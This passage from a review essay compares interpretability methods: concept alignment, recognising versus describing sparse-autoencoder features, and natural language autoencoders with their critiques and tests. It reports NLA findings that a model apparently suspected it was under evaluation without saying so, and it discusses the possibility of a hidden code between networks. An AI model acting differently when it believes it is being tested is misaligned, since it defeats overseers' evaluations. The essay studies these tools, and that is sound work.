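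On this account, interpretability depends on how the units relate to a reader's concepts, while faithfulness depends on how they relate to the model's internal state. Units can therefore match a reader's concepts without being faithful, and the reverse is also possible. The best reply is that a builder can hold the reader constant as well as the procedure. The builder can then compare two sets of units with the same group of radiologists, and the result holds for radiologists.

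Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation procedure still matters in two ways. First, only the concepts that appear in explanations need aligned units. A model that sorts apples by ripeness may need an aligned unit for red but not for blue. Which concepts appear depends on the procedure, so a surrogate limited to five weights needs fewer aligned units than one that shows every weight. Second, aligned units do not guarantee understanding, because an explanation can still overload or confuse the reader.

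Measuring alignment is also difficult because the labels have to come from the intended readers, and crowd workers cannot stand in for medical specialists. With ten yes/no concepts, matching a scrambled representation to a person's concepts could take up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 labelled examples, whereas the number needed for an aligned representation grows only in proportion to the number of concepts. Existing measures also don't suit concepts that affect one another, such as the temperature and colour of hot metal. Marconato and colleagues' account is entirely mathematical, and they did not try the naming game with real people.

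### Recognising a feature without describing it

In the naming game, understanding a unit means being able to name it. Paulo and Belrose require only that a person can recognise when a feature is active, and they question the common assumption that its meaning must fit into a few words. People often recognise a face they couldn't describe well enough for a stranger to find it in a crowd. Human evaluators succeed at intruder detection, which suggests that people can also recognise features they couldn't easily describe.

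Verbal descriptions are still useful. An auditor has to search a hundred thousand features and report on some of them, and without words can share an intuition with a colleague only by showing the examples again. A description also lets the auditor make predictions about texts that nobody has looked at yet.

The definition of interpretability affects whether features can be judged separately from the procedure that explains them. If an interpretable feature must have a short description, every test has to involve whoever writes that description. A better explainer model could then make an uninterpretable feature interpretable without any change to the feature. Requiring only that a good short description *exists* avoids this problem, but a failed search never proves that there isn't one, because nobody can try every description. Estimating class error from the best explanation found so far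 involves the same difficulty.

Recognition does not have this problem, but it is a fairly weak test, because telling active texts from inactive ones does not require knowing how active the feature is. Paulo and Belrose mention a stricter test from their other work, in which they replaced features' real activations with predicted ones while the language model was running. If the predictions were good enough, the model should have kept working almost as well as before, but the results were mostly negative.

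A feature can also be easy to describe but hard to recognise from the texts that activate it, as with the feature that promotes words about reputation. Recognition is therefore the better standard for judging a set of features, and description is better for judging a pipeline that has to produce written explanations. A builder who reports only one of them will misjudge some features.

### Explanations without separate units

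With an SAE, someone can at least examine the features before anyone describes them. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) removes that step. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at the AI company Anthropic, and the researcher Slava Chalnev arrived at a similar one independently. An NLA consists of two adapted copies of the language model under study:

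1. The *verbalizer* receives one activation vector in place of a word in its prompt, and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
2. The *reconstructor*, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, reads this text and tries to reproduce the vector.

Untrained copies produce nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both on summaries. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarises the text that led to each activation. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. They then train the two together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the reconstruction comes to the original. The score is

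```
variance explained  =  1  −  (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)
```

It starts at 0.3 to 0.4 after the early training on summaries and reaches 0.6 to 0.8. This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. The text stays readable because of that early training and a penalty for drifting from the style of the summaries.

Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presents direct readability as an advantage over SAEs and attribution graphs, which "don't speak for themselves". But this readability also removes a check. An SAE pipeline tests the features by reconstruction and the descriptions by detection or fuzzing, whereas an NLA's text is both the representation and the explanation, so one score has to cover both.

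Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this score covers only half the job. To rebuild an activation, a text has to identify it, but need not say correctly what it does. One of their examples is a state that responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". The table shows the limiting case, in which naming those words already gives the reconstructor all it can use:

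| What the text adds about the state's role | Reconstruction | What should happen if someone suppresses the state |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Same | No prediction |
| The model is deciding to soften bad news | Same | Bad news becomes blunter |
| The model is estimating the reader's social class | Same | The answer stops adapting to the reader's class |

An intervention could distinguish the second text from the third, but the reconstruction score can't. In practice, the extra words usually shift the reconstruction a little. Šekrst and Geld reply that the text then scores higher for moving the reconstructed vector closer to the original, whether or not the claim is true.

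Indirect evidence from the original study fits this reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from the explanations and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more harm than deleting false ones, and deleting false but related claims did more harm than deleting unrelated ones, though the trends were noisy. As Šekrst and Geld point out, all the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment did not test any claim about what the model was doing.

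This matters most where there is no ground truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to find cases where a model seemed to suspect it was being tested but didn't say so. NLA explanations that mentioned this suspicion were more common in evaluations than in real use, and became rarer when the prompts were more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between evaluations and real use. But a state that responds to how artificial a prompt looks would behave the same way, so the evidence doesn't show that the model believes it is being tested. Prompts that look artificial but clearly aren't tests would help distinguish the two possibilities.

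Their point about the score is correct, but they don't measure how often explanations get a state's role wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues never treated the score as proof. They advise reading explanations for recurring themes, because details are often invented, and they checked their case studies by other means. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, and its NLA explanations suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which translated prompts had untranslated answers.

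### Testing a method that shows only its text

Several tests are possible even when only the text can be inspected, and the simplest is a baseline without any explanation. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studied an NLA whose verbalizer sees activations from 12 consecutive positions. Its explanations copied 11.2 consecutive tokens from the document on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the document, without an explanation, explained 0.64 of the variance, against about 0.8 for this NLA. Quoting the document can therefore achieve much of the score, so a variance score means little without such a baseline. The study did not consider this a major problem at present, judging by its other evaluations.

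If the reconstruction also survives rewording the explanations, the information is in the meaning of the text rather than in a private code between the two networks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such a code. Claims about the input can be checked against the input, and Šekrst and Geld propose treating the error rate on these claims as a minimum error rate for claims that nobody can check. That seems prudent, though they concede that the two rates may differ. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a forum post, calls an unlikely explanation "implausible" rather than false because there is no true explanation to compare it with.

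*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests the method as a whole. NLAs handled word analogies in a way that suggests a systematic mapping from activations to language. They also explained nearly as much variance on lightly retrained versions of the original model. These results are encouraging, but they don't show whether a particular sentence produced by an NLA is true.

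Editing an explanation comes closer to testing a single claim in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the NLA's explanation mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit words to mouse words, reconstructed activations from both versions of the explanation, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with a word such as "mouse" or "house". Šekrst and Geld propose applying the same method to claims about a state's role. If editing a claim leaves the reconstruction unchanged, the score does not support that claim. If the reconstruction changes, the researcher can steer the model with the difference and see whether its behaviour changes as it should if the claim is true.

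This test is better at rejecting claims than at confirming them. In another experiment, according to an explanation, the model expected a reward for even numbers, and changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation changed the model's answers. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that the added vector may simply have worked like a new instruction in the prompt. A successful edit therefore shows that the model responds to the edited content, but not that the original state played the role described.

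### Building, testing and crediting the parts

"The two parts are separate" can mean three different things. A builder may be able to replace one part without changing the other. A researcher may be able to test one part with the other held fixed or left out. Or it may be possible to say how much each part contributed to a result. The objections affect these claims differently:

| Difficulty | Separate building | Separate testing | Separate credit |
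|---|---|---|---|
| Features fitted to a hypothesis | No, because a new hypothesis needs new training | Only together with the hypothesis | No |
| Interpretability depends on the reader | Unaffected | Possible for a stated reader | Holds only for that reader |
| Feature recognisable but hard to describe | Unaffected | Possible by recognition, but not if a description is required | Depends on the same choice |
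| Text is both representation and explanation | No | Only for the whole method or single claims | No |
| Units and procedure interact | Unaffected | Possible | No fixed share for either part |

The problem in the last row affects even pipelines that avoid the other difficulties. SAE features and the method for finding circuits are easy to swap and to test separately, but the advantage of SAE features over neurons depended on the attribution method. The claim that credit can be assigned separately to the representation and the explanation procedure is therefore the weakest of the three. The first claim, that each part can be replaced independently, does not hold for an NLA, because the same text serves as both representation and explanation.
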